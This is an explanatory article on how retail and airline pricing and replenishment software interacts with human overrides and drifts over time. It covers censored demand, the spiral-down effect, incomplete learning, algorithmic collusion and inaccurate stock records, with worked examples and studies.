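The Spanish fashion chain Zara introduced software that recommended a weekly clearance price for each category of clothes. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara let its country managers override the software, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied their decisions from 2010 to 2013.

In the winter 2010 sale, managers in the 34 countries where Zara owned its stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations. Managers in 22 franchise countries followed 46.4%, and they chose a price below the recommended one in 38.5% of cases. When managers deviated, they often cut a price that the software had recommended keeping. Across all categories, the median recommended cut that week was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

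The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, which the software also maximized, so their incentives weren't the problem. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca blame an old rule of thumb. Before the software arrived, managers usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of selling, and they kept doing so afterwards. Each extra week the stock would last made them about one percentage point more likely to deviate. But clearing the shelves can be a mistake, since selling 60 coats at $50 brings in more than selling 100 at $25.

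Zara changed the screen twice. In 2011 it started showing managers their revenue relative to the full-price value of their stock. This had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the same figure from the previous year for comparison, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points. The increase was greatest among managers who had previously followed the fewest.

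All managers received the new screens at the same time, so the researchers had to use the managers of Zara's own stores as a comparison group, which is weaker than random assignment. They also measured how often managers deviated from the recommendations, but not how much each deviation earned or lost, and some of the cuts may have been right. The pilot is the main reason to believe that the recommendations were better on average. Still, a shop would be unwise to escalate a price only because stock is high, as this encourages the cuts that Zara was trying to prevent. The reviewer should see the expected revenue from both prices next to the stock figure.

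Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, went further and blocked overrides at random. Its algorithm chooses a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country every week, within hard limits that include a maximum weekly change. Category managers, who know a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the discount, but only with a lower or equal price. They set the same discount in every country. Overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

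Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two experiments that blocked managers' price overrides. They ranked the overrides in advance by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all from the half of overrides with the worst predictions. The managers didn't know about it. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, whether or not managers had overridden the price. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides on the products that would otherwise have had them.

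| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-ranked half | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse-ranked half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better-ranked half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the better-ranked overrides reduced profit on those products by almost a third, so the managers evidently had information that the algorithm lacked. Other overrides did harm, and one likely reason is that the managers used the same discount in every country. Prices varied more between countries after Zalando blocked the overrides.

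The 237% gain needs caution, partly because it is a percentage of a small profit, which makes any improvement look large. Huelden and colleagues also note that the whole sample of the first experiment corresponds to the worse-ranked half in the second. The estimated gain for that half was only 11%, and it is too imprecise to rule out zero. The managers' discounts were much deeper in the first experiment, which may explain part of the gap. Two weeks is also too short to find out what happened to the clothes that didn't sell at the higher price, which may have needed an even bigger discount later. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando.

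The ranking still appears to separate good overrides from bad ones, and it uses a forecast the company already had. A firm could accept the best-ranked overrides immediately and send the worst to a second person for review. Huelden and colleagues suggest letting managers exceed the normal limits when the algorithm's forecast supports their price.

The evidence on hotels comes from past prices and a statistical model instead of an experiment. Huelden and colleagues cite Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), who found that hotel managers may have private information, or think they do, without setting better prices than the software recommends. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* estimates that hotels would earn more revenue if they let the software set all prices.

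Part of the problem is that changing a price takes effort. Suppose a room costs $100, the best price is $110, and the manager ignores any recommended change smaller than $15. If the software recommends $110, the price stays at $100. Software designed to get the price as close as possible to $110 will therefore recommend $115, which the manager accepts. The room is then $5 too expensive instead of $10 too cheap, but automatic pricing would have charged $110. Requiring approval for every small change can therefore distort the recommendations. It is better to make small changes automatically and have people review the large ones.

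Sales to other businesses leave more room for judgment. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) worked with an aluminium retailer whose salespeople quoted a price to each customer. They trained a model on each salesperson's past quotes and showed the salesperson its price in real time, which raised profit by 11% in a field experiment. The model copied the salesperson's policy but applied it more consistently. However, they estimate that the salespeople did better than the model on unusual or complex quotes. The retailer should therefore send a quote to a person when it is unlike earlier ones, even if the amount is modest.

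### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Private information is the best reason for an override, but people often give it the wrong weight. In three experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that participants tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

A manager who always orders the midpoint between the software's forecast and their own can trust the software too much in one week and too little in another. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units in both weeks. In the first, the manager knows about a festival next door and correctly expects sales of 200. The manager orders 150, so the shop runs short by 50 units and loses $500 of margin. In the second, the manager has only a hunch that sales will be 140, and the software is right. The manager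 orders 120, and 20 units go unsold.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A manager who can see that local events aren't among the inputs should make a large adjustment for the festival, but may not need to make one for a hunch about the weather if the software already has the forecast. An escalation message should therefore list the inputs the software used.

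Chen and colleagues work out mathematically when a person's knowledge helps. In their model, the person sets a ceiling based on experience. For example, a petrol station manager might cap the price at $5.00 a gallon because the station around the corner charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best price as it collects data and the manager's rule doesn't improve, the cap usually doesn't help once there is enough data.

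The cap can help even with plenty of data if the algorithm doesn't take proper account of competitors' prices, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or uses data that contain errors. The detailed results apply to linear regression, which fits a straight line to past sales, but each of these situations is also a practical trigger for escalation. A new shop across the road or a broken data feed is a better reason to ask a person than a price that looks high.

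Incentives can lead even a well-informed person to override an algorithm badly. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports on a study of managers who could overrule a model's advice about which products to stock. Their judgment helped when the model had little historical data or conditions were uncertain. But other people in the process had competing interests and often influenced managers to refuse products that would probably have sold. The McDonald's franchisees who object to price cuts have a similar conflict with headquarters. A firm should send escalated cases to someone whose pay depends on the result the firm cares about, because even a well-placed threshold doesn't correct for bad incentives.

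### How an override changes later prices

An override also affects what the software learns. Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang study this in a model called "Human-in-the-Loop Dynamic Pricing". Cohen works with the consulting company CRA, which published a summary, CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026). The process has four steps:

1. The software estimates demand from past sales and recommends a price.
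2. A manager accepts the price or replaces it.
3. Customers respond to the final price.
4. The software adds those sales to its data and calculates its next recommendation.

The manager's decision in step 2 therefore changes the data in step 4. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) gives a simple model of step 2. The final price is the recommended one with probability p and the person's preferred price with probability 1 − p, where p depends on the circumstances. The software decides alone if p is always 1, and the person does if p is always 0. Otherwise, both affect the data the software learns from.

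According to CRA, a manager and the software together can earn more than either alone, but only if the manager's judgment differs enough from the software's to improve the software's learning. The manager's judgment must also not be so biased that it cancels the benefit of using the software.

The $20 example item shows why both conditions matter, though these numbers don't come from the model. In the earlier case, a wrong estimate kept the software at its $25 ceiling, where it earned $960 a week instead of $1,000. If the manager lowers the price to $24 every other week, the two prices are so close that the software needs about 860 weeks to distinguish an elasticity of 1.5 from one of 2. If the manager lowers it to $20 instead, the software needs about 29 weeks.

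The software learns faster from a larger price difference, but this can cost the shop too much. Suppose the manager lowers the price to $12 every other week indefinitely. The software quickly learns the correct elasticity and charges $20 in the remaining weeks. The shop earns an average of $778 a week, with $1,000 in the weeks at $20 and $556 in the weeks at $12. It would have earned more at the wrong price of $25 without the manager's changes.

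Overrides can also distort the software's estimate of how customers respond to price. Suppose the manager charges $25 in normal weeks and cuts the price to $20 only when roadworks keep a fifth of the customers away. The shop sells 64 units in a normal week and 80 in a week with roadworks. The software calculates an elasticity of 1 from these figures, although the true value is 2, and it will keep setting the price at the ceiling for as long as it uses that estimate. The price cut may have been sensible, but the shop needs to record the reason for it and let the software use that information.

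According to CRA's summary, early overrides are valuable mainly because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. In the example, correcting the software's estimate is worth $40 a week, which adds up to $4,000 if the shop will sell the item for another 100 weeks, but only $200 if five weeks are left.

The break-even formula can include this benefit. Let V be the expected value of what the software learns from a review. Escalation is then worthwhile when q × r × L + V > C, or

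q > (C − V)/(rL).

If each review gives the software information worth $2, the 3.1% threshold falls to 1.9%. If the overrides give it misleading information, V is negative and the threshold rises. A shop should therefore review more of a new product's prices in its first months and fewer later. The car-parts experiments support the same policy for a different reason, which is that merchants have more information than the software about products with little sales history.

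The model is theoretical, and field experiments like Zalando's are too short to test its predictions about learning. Testing them would require assigning some products to early review and others to late review, then comparing the prices the software recommends months later.

### Approving without looking

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system because it is usually right. It is the opposite fault to overriding the system needlessly, and it is harder to see in the records because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one.

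Franchise managers at Zara followed the pricing software more often when they had more prices to set. Each additional price category in a product group made them 1.5 percentage points less likely to deviate from it. The effect is statistically weak, and managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to deviate. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the franchise managers may have understood that the software was most useful for complicated problems, which would make following it sensible. But they also cite Snyder and colleagues (2022), who found that workers relied more on an algorithm when their workload was higher, and experiments from the late 1990s in which people preferred an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong.

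At Zalando, the second check on overrides was superficial by design. Pricing managers approved the category managers' proposals in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked whether the overall level of discounts suited each country but didn't look at individual prices, so their approval didn't mean they had judged whether a discount made sense for the product.

The right to override may encourage people to rely on an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to software. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the version, and the share was significantly higher when they could override the software's decisions. This is good for a firm that wants its staff to use the software, but only if they keep checking the prices.

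People don't always become complacent. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues of a child-protection hotline, where a technical fault sometimes gave staff the wrong risk score. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong. This result may not apply to retail, because staff who consider one family at a time have far more reason to look closely than someone with 300 prices to approve.

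In a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) on loan applications, evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone, but only because the evaluators sometimes disagreed with the algorithm. The evaluators helped most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice and overruled it for that reason. In pricing, a reviewer who always agrees with the software adds the expense of a review without changing any prices.

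A low override rate may mean that reviewers are complacent or that the software is right. A firm can find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong prices to the review queue and making sure they never reach customers. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 50, the share of errors fixed is 40% instead of the assumed 80%, and the escalation threshold rises from 3.1% to about 6.3%. The firm should then send that reviewer fewer, riskier cases, which also leaves more time for each one.

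## How do these systems drift without anyone noticing?

Drift can start outside the system, when customers, costs and competitors change and software that learned from last year's sales may keep setting prices and orders for last year's market. It can also start inside the system, even if the market never changes, because the software's prices and orders affect which sales it records, and it uses those records to calculate the next prices and orders.

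Drift that comes from a system's own data, unlike drift from outside changes, would continue even if the outside world stood still. The distinction matters because giving more weight to recent data, the usual remedy for outside change, can speed up the drift that a system causes itself.

### When the world changes

Suppose customers for the $20 example item become more sensitive to price, so that the elasticity rises from 2 to 3, while sales at $20 stay at 100 units a week. The most profitable price is now $15, at which the shop would sell about 237 units a week and earn $1,185. At $20 it still earns $1,000, as before, so the problem doesn't show up in its accounts.

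Software that gives equal weight to the last 52 weeks takes a year to drop all the old data. A 13-week window adapts four times as fast, but its estimates are less precise. If weekly sales vary randomly by 15% and prices vary by 10%, the typical error in the elasticity estimate is about 0.2 with 52 weeks of data and 0.4 with 13. When the true elasticity is 2, an error of 0.4 produces a price of $26.67 or $17.14 instead of $20.

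In *Chasing Demand*, Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study a seller whose demand changes over time. They cap the total change with a "variation budget" and compare the seller's revenue with that of a seller who knows every change in advance. Even the best pricing policy loses some revenue to this outside drift, and they design policies that come close to the minimum loss.

Hard limits catch little of this drift, although a margin floor can catch some of it when costs rise. If the best price falls from $20 to $15, a floor of $12 and a ceiling of $25 still allow both prices.

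### Censored demand

A shop's records show what customers bought, which can be less than what they wanted. When an item sells out, the system doesn't record the customers who came too late. This problem, called censored demand, can lead replenishment software to order less and less.

Suppose demand for the example item alternates between 80 units one week and 120 the next. The software forecasts each week's demand as the average of the previous two weeks' sales and stocks exactly that amount. The shop sold 80 and 120 units in the last two weeks without running short, so it starts with 100 in stock.

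| Weeks | Stock each week | Sales in the weak and strong week | Average forecast error, measured on sales | Average forecast error, measured on demand | Unmet demand in the strong week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 80 and 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3–4 | 90 | 80 and 90 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 80 and 85 | 2.5 | 20 | 35 |
| 7–8 | 82.5 | 80 and 82.5 | 1.25 | 20 | 37.5 |

In the first strong week, 120 customers want the item but the shop has only 100 units. The software records sales of 100, averages them with the 80 from the week before, and stocks 90. In the next strong week the shop can sell only 90, and the stock falls to 85. The gap between the stock and 80 halves every two weeks. Eventually the shop sells 80 units every week and earns $800 instead of $1,000.

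The figures on the manager's dashboard improve throughout. The forecast error measured against sales falls from 10 units towards zero, and the stock left over after weak weeks falls from 20 units towards zero. The error measured against demand stays at 20 units, but the shop can't calculate it because it never recorded the demand.

Safety stock can prevent this. With its 40 extra units, the shop in the running example would have 140 units for a strong week of 120 and would never sell out. With only 10 extra units, the stock would settle at 100 and the shop would turn away 20 customers in every strong week. The protection also disappears if the software bases the safety stock on how much recorded sales vary, because in the table that variation shrinks while the variation in demand stays the same. *RMM* (2022), which describes software for estimating demand from sales records, notes that unrecorded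 customers lower the estimated average and variance of demand.

*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates the same problem with exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that gives the most weight to recent weeks. In the simulation, the stock level keeps falling after a stockout. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since any inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand. That objection is reasonable for a shop with a few hundred products but weaker for a store with over 100,000. The paper proposes a method that treats sales in a sold-out week as a minimum for demand instead of a measurement of it. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) describes the same difficulty for airlines, where past bookings can understate demand because the airline refused some customers or the cabin was full.

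Censoring affects prices differently. Suppose an online shop sells a download that costs nothing to supply, and the most a visitor would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. The best price is $20. Half the visitors buy at that price, so the shop earns an average of $10 per visitor. Now suppose the shop records every buyer but only a quarter of the visitors who leave without buying. Of every 100 visitors at $20, it records 50 buyers and an average of 12.5 non-buyers, so 80% of visitors appear to buy.

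*Model-Free Assortment Pricing with Transaction Data* (2021) works out the effect on the price. If a is the most any visitor would pay and z is the share of non-buyers who are recorded, the price that looks best is a/(1 + √z). When a is $40 and a quarter of non-buyers are recorded, the shop charges $26.67 and earns $8.89 per visitor. With 1% recorded, it charges $36.36 and earns $3.31. This error doesn't grow by itself, but it would if a smaller share of non-buyers were recorded, for example because more visitors refused tracking cookies. A $25 ceiling would correct part of the error.

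The usual caps on order size or total spending don't stop stock from falling, because they only block orders that are too large. A 5% limit on the change in stock would slow the first two cuts, of 10% and 5.6%, but wouldn't affect the third, of 2.9%. A fixed minimum of 95 units would stop the fall at 95, but a minimum defined as a share of recent sales would fall along with the sales.

### The spiral-down effect

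Even software that records every customer can also spiral downwards if its model of why they bought is wrong. The best-known case comes from airlines, which sell similar seats at several fares. A protection level is the number of seats the airline holds back for customers who will pay more. With two fares, the airline sells discount tickets until only the protected seats remain, then sells only at the full fare.

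Littlewood's rule, published in 1972, chooses the protection level. Let f₁ be the full fare, f₂ the discount fare, D the number of full-fare customers and ℓ the protection level. Selling another discount ticket brings in f₂ for certain. Holding the seat back brings in f₁ only if enough full-fare customers come, so the airline should protect more seats until

P(D > ℓ) = f₂/f₁.

With fares of 400 and 100, the airline should protect seats until the chance of filling another one at the full fare falls to 25%, so ℓ is the 75th percentile of full-fare demand.

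The rule is right if full-fare and discount customers are separate groups and the discount customers book first. But some customers will pay full fare only if they can't get a discount, so full-fare sales depend on how many discount seats the airline offers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows that if an airline overlooks this, its protection levels, full-fare sales and revenue can fall flight after flight.

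*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that restates and extends their results, works through an example. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to travel on each flight. All of them would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The software uses its record of full-fare demand on all past flights.

| Flight | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Discount sales | Revenue |
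|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 onwards | 10, later 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight the airline protects every seat for full-fare customers, which is the best policy here. It sells 50 full-fare tickets, so the software estimates full-fare demand at 50 and protects 50 seats on the next flight. The other 10 seats go on sale at the discount fare, and ten customers who would have paid full fare buy them. The software then records full-fare demand of 40. After three flights with 40, the 75th percentile of its records drops to 40, so it releases 10 more seats at the discount fare. Eventually every customer pays the discount fare of 100, and revenue is 75% lower than on the first flight.

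The decline slows because the software gives every past flight equal weight, so each stage lasts about four times as long as the one before. An airline that used only its last four flights would reach the minimum revenue on flight 14 instead of flight 257. For a weekly flight, that is about three months instead of almost five years. Relying on recent data speeds up this kind of drift because recent data is the most distorted.

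The spiral doesn't always happen. Cooper and colleagues assume a forecasting method that would become accurate if the protection levels stopped changing. Eijken restates their conditions for an airline that, as in the example, has only flexible customers, gets the same number d of them on every flight, and records them all:

- if d is less than the number of seats, the protection level never rises and eventually reaches zero;
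- if d equals the number of seats, the protection level stays where it started;
- if d is greater than the number of seats, the protection level rises until it equals d, and everyone who gets a seat pays the full fare.

(The last two results assume that the airline starts by protecting no more seats than the plane has.)

When demand is random, whether the protection level spirals down depends on the fares. Suppose recorded full-fare demand averages the same as the current protection level. If the software assumes that demand follows a normal distribution with a known variance, the level spirals down whenever the discount fare is more than half the full fare. Littlewood's rule then sets the level below the average of past demand, recorded demand on the next flight averages that lower level, and the software cuts the level again. If the software assumes an exponential distribution, in which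 small numbers are the most common, the threshold is about 37% (1/e) of the full fare.

A shop that reserves some of its remaining stock for full-price customers could have the same problem. A 40% markdown leaves the price at 60% of the original, above both thresholds.

Real losses are likely to be smaller than 75%, because not every customer is flexible. In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers wanted only discount tickets, 50 were flexible and 50 wanted only full-fare tickets. The best protection level was 95. Using its mistaken model, the airline would have set the level at 70 before any updating, losing about 6% of the best possible revenue. As the software learned from sales, the level fell towards zero over about 2,000 flights,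 and the loss grew to about 27%.

In Eijken's simulation, with about 100 customers, half of them flexible, for 100 seats, one forecasting method lost 7% of revenue in fewer than five flights. An extended version of the rule, which allows for customers who switch to a higher fare, reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it. The assumption that each fare attracts a separate group of customers is still common enough that *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) calls it the main limitation of the classical models and proposes replacements in which demand at one fare depends on the others.

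Limits on prices can't stop the spiral because neither fare changes. Limiting changes in the protection level to 10 seats per flight doesn't help either, because the level never falls by more than 10 at once. A fixed minimum of 40 protected seats would stop the decline at a revenue of 14,000, which is far better than 5,000. But to choose that minimum, someone must know what customers would pay, and the sales records no longer show this.

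### Incomplete learning

A price can also stay wrong, as when a ceiling keeps the software from collecting sales data at other prices. This can happen without a limit when the software always charges the price that would be best if its latest estimate were exactly right, which researchers call certainty-equivalent pricing. According to *Adaptive Pricing in Insurance* (2019), this method is popular because it separates the statistical problem from choosing the best price.

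Suppose this time that demand for the example item is linear, and the shop sells an average of 300 − 10p units a week at price p. With a unit cost of $10, the best price is again $20, which sells 100 units and makes a profit of $1,000. In the first week the shop charges $20, but rain keeps 10 customers away and the shop sells only 90 units. In the second week it charges $18 and sells 120, the average for that price.

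The software draws a line through these two points and estimates demand as 390 − 15p. The best price on that line is $18, with predicted sales of 120. The shop charges $18 in the third week and sells exactly 120, so the estimate doesn't change and the software charges $18 again. The shop earns $960 a week instead of $1,000 because of one rainy week.

In a real shop, the price would vary a little from week to week by chance, but often too little to reveal the error. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using CVP* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) shows that a seller who uses certainty-equivalent pricing may never learn the best price, because the method focuses too much on immediate revenue and too little on collecting information.

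Their remedy, controlled variance pricing, forces the price to vary. The software charges the price that looks best, but it must stay outside an interval around the average of its past prices. This interval slowly shrinks as data accumulates. If the average is about $18 and the interval extends $1 either side, the software must charge at least $19 or at most $17. At $19 it predicts 105 sales and gets 110 on average, and at $17 it predicts 135 and gets 130. Both results show that customers are less sensitive to price than it had estimated.

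Such methods don't have to be expensive in the long run. Keskin and Zeevi show that the basic method suffers from incomplete learning, but that some variants of it lose revenue at the slowest rate any policy can achieve. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) finds that a straight-line model of demand can be good enough even when true demand is quite different, if the seller uses a suitable policy for changing prices.

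A seller with limited stock and repeated selling seasons often has to change its price as the stock runs down, which can give its software enough variation to learn from. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a study of software that sets prices and advertising bids for an online retailer, cites earlier work by den Boer and Zwart in which this variation let a slightly modified version of certainty-equivalent pricing learn. The study's own software switched advertising on and off depending on the stock and time left, which kept producing data on how many people clicked. But a zero bid produces no useful data about clicks, so if the software wrongly estimates that advertising is unprofitable and stops bidding, it may never collect the data to correct that estimate.

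Pure trial and error can be a slow alternative. In the same study, a method that learned without a model of demand needed thousands of selling seasons to come within 5% of the best possible result.

Ordinary hard limits don't catch a price that is stuck at $18. The price is well between the floor and the ceiling, and rate limits don't block it because it isn't changing. A cap on the number of price changes can make the problem worse by reducing the variation that the software needs. It helps to require the price to differ from its recent average by at least, say, 5% in a few weeks each quarter, which is almost the opposite of a rate limit. The firm then has to check that its other limits allow that much variation.

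### Models that ignore competitors

Pricing software often estimates demand as though the seller had no competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of the best-selling products on Amazon used pricing algorithms that considered competitors' prices. Leaving competitors out is simpler, and some researchers thought it might do no harm because the sales data already reflect what competitors charge. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) tested this idea. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary of the results, two sellers who use such models can settle at prices other than the normal competitive ones.

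The equation that Hansen and colleagues use for their own simulations shows how. A seller that charges p while its competitor charges q sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

units, and supplying them costs nothing. The competitive price, from which neither seller could gain by moving alone, is 0.40. If the two sellers acted as one company, they would both charge 0.80.

Suppose the software doesn't include q. If the competitor's price has nothing to do with the seller's own, the software correctly estimates that a price increase of 0.10 costs 0.09 units. But if both prices tend to rise together, the competitor's increase sends 0.06 units back, and the software estimates a loss of only 0.03. Customers appear to be less sensitive to price than they are, so the software raises the price. (The paper's abstract says that sellers overestimate price sensitivity, but in this equation the error makes customers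 look less sensitive.)

When a seller raises its price by 1, the competitor's price typically changes by some amount r. If both sellers make the same mistake, their prices settle at 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6r).

| How the two prices move | r | Price where both settle | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 1 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| Partly together | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.171 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
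| In opposite directions | −1 | 0.27 | 0.107 |

The mistake can therefore push prices either up or down. Two supermarkets' prices could move in opposite directions if, for example, the stores avoided running promotions in the same week. Each promotion would then win customers partly because the other store had just ended its own, and the software would overestimate how well price cuts work.

Hansen and colleagues show that prices can start to move together without contact between the sellers. In their simulations, each seller's software chose from 91 prices. For each price, it calculated the average profit so far plus a bonus that was larger for prices it had rarely tried, and it charged the price with the highest total. They ran the simulation 500 times for each level of random noise in profits, and each run lasted 2 million pricing periods.

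The median price in the last 1,000 periods was 0.47, close to the competitive level, when results were very noisy, and 0.75 when there was the least noise. When there is little noise, two copies of the same software get similar results, so they try similar prices at the same times. Hansen and colleagues prove that with no noise and only two possible prices, both sellers charge identical prices from the third period onwards and almost always choose the high one. They explain in an appendix that, to each seller, the competitor's price looks like random error.

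A little deliberate randomness fixed the problem. When the software charged a random price in 1% of periods and the price with the highest average profit in the rest, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. The same kind of remedy works for incomplete learning, but here the two sellers must also experiment independently.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive. Hansen and colleagues studied the top two sellers of 830 best-selling products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. Where demand seemed most stable, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. But the researchers couldn't observe the sellers' software, costs or sales, and they don't claim their mechanism is the only explanation.

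When both sellers' prices are too high, their owners have little reason to notice, because both earn a third more at 0.80 than at 0.40, while customers pay double. Each seller is still making a mistake individually, since it could earn more (0.256) by cutting its price to 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80.

A common guardrail, requiring a shop's price to stay close to a competitor's, makes the problem worse because the two prices then move together. When Hansen and colleagues had one seller match the other's price, the median price was between 0.65 and 0.80 at every noise level. A ceiling based on unit cost or a fixed reference can stop the rise if it is below the price the software is drifting towards. If prices drift down instead, a margin floor limits how far they can fall.

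### Wrong stock records

Replenishment software relies on a stock record, which goes up when a delivery arrives and down when a cashier scans an item. Theft, breakage and delivery mistakes change the stock on the shelf without changing the record.

Suppose a shop sells five units of an item a week and has a target stock of 10. Each week the software orders the target minus the recorded stock. Thieves take one unit a month, and nobody counts the shelf. After four months the record is four units too high, so a delivery that should bring the stock up to 10 brings it up to 6, which is still enough for a normal week. After ten months the record shows 10 units, but the shelf is empty. The software orders nothing because the recorded stock matches the target. With no sales, the record never falls, and the software never orders the item again.

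The item could disappear even sooner. From the sixth month, the shelf holds at most four units after a delivery, so the shop loses sales and the forecast falls, which is censored demand again. The lower forecast lowers the target, so a smaller record error is enough to reach it. In the reports, the item looks well stocked but out of fashion. If the margin is $10, the shop loses $50 a week until somebody checks. The first errors come from outside the software, but its own data then keeps the problem going.

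Records can also be too low, for example after staff find a lost box. The software then orders units that the shop doesn't need, and this excess stock is easier to notice than an empty space on a shelf.

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman examined nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. A retailer with limited time for counting should therefore probably choose which categories to count before choosing stores.

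Other figures are similar. ECR Group gives a range of 65% to 80% from earlier research. RGIS, which sells stock counts and so benefits from such findings, reports that a larger study of about a million product records at seven European retailers found errors in around 60%. Records that were too high were off by 6.6 units on average, and those that were too low by 6.0. A more recent study of about 24,000 products at 11 shops of a British grocer also looked at why records don't match what is on the shelves. In its account of that study, Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record* says almost no retail software checks whether the stock figure is correct.

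Many errors are small, and their effect depends on how fast the product sells, so an error rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of products are missing from the shelf. If the record for the $20 example item is 7 units too high, the shop will rarely notice that it has 133 units after a delivery instead of 140. The same error on a product with a target of 6 units stops all orders. Slow-selling products are the most vulnerable, and staff have the least reason to check them.

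Caps on orders and spending don't catch an order of zero. A minimum stock level can miss it too, because the software compares the minimum with the stock record. If the record shows 10 units, a minimum of five is met even when the shelf is empty.

A limit that doesn't depend on the record works better. For example, the shop could require at least one small delivery every eight weeks of any product it still intends to sell. Sales then resume if the shelf was empty, and the shop has a few units too many if the record was right. The shop could also escalate any product that normally sells every week but has sold nothing for two weeks, and have someone check the shelf.

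## Which tests detect drift, and how quickly?

Weekly sales of the $20 example item vary by about 15 units around their average of 100, even when nothing is wrong. A drift test has to distinguish a lasting change from this chance variation. A shop can make any test faster by accepting more false alarms, so detection times mean little without the false-alarm rate.

### The tracking signal

Stock planners have used a test called the tracking signal since the 1960s. It shows whether forecast errors are adding up in one direction. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, gives the formulas for software that uses exponential smoothing, and refers readers to a 1963 book by R. G. Brown for the reasons to monitor such forecasts. If e is the week's sales minus the forecast, the software updates three numbers:

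- running total = previous total + e;
- mean absolute deviation (MAD) = α|e| + (1 − α) × previous MAD;
- tracking signal = |running total| / MAD.

The MAD is the typical size of an error, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest week. If the forecasts are right on average, positive and negative errors cancel out, so the total stays near zero.

Suppose demand for the example item falls by about a tenth. The table uses an α of 0.1 for both the forecast and the MAD. The MAD starts at 12, which is typical for sales that vary by 15 units.

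| Week | Forecast | Sales | Error | Running total | MAD | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 88 | −12.0 | −12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 97 | −1.8 | −13.8 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 81 | −17.6 | −31.4 | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 84 | −12.9 | −44.3 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 95.6 | 90 | −5.6 | −49.9 | 11.1 | 4.5 |

No single week looks odd, since even the worst is only 19 units below the old average. But every error is negative, and the signal passes 4 in week 5.

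SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, which documents an older release of its business software, gives a default limit of 4 for the signal. When an item's signal exceeds its limit, the planner gets a message to check the forecasting model. Items within their limits produce no message, so the limit determines which forecasts a person looks at.

A limit of 4 may be too low. Gardner simulated 1,000 sales histories to find limits that would give one false alarm in 100 periods. With the α values in the table, the limit had to be about 6.3. Even with one false alarm per 100 periods, a retailer checking 100,000 items weekly would get about 1,000 false alarms a week, enough to cause the alert overload described earlier.

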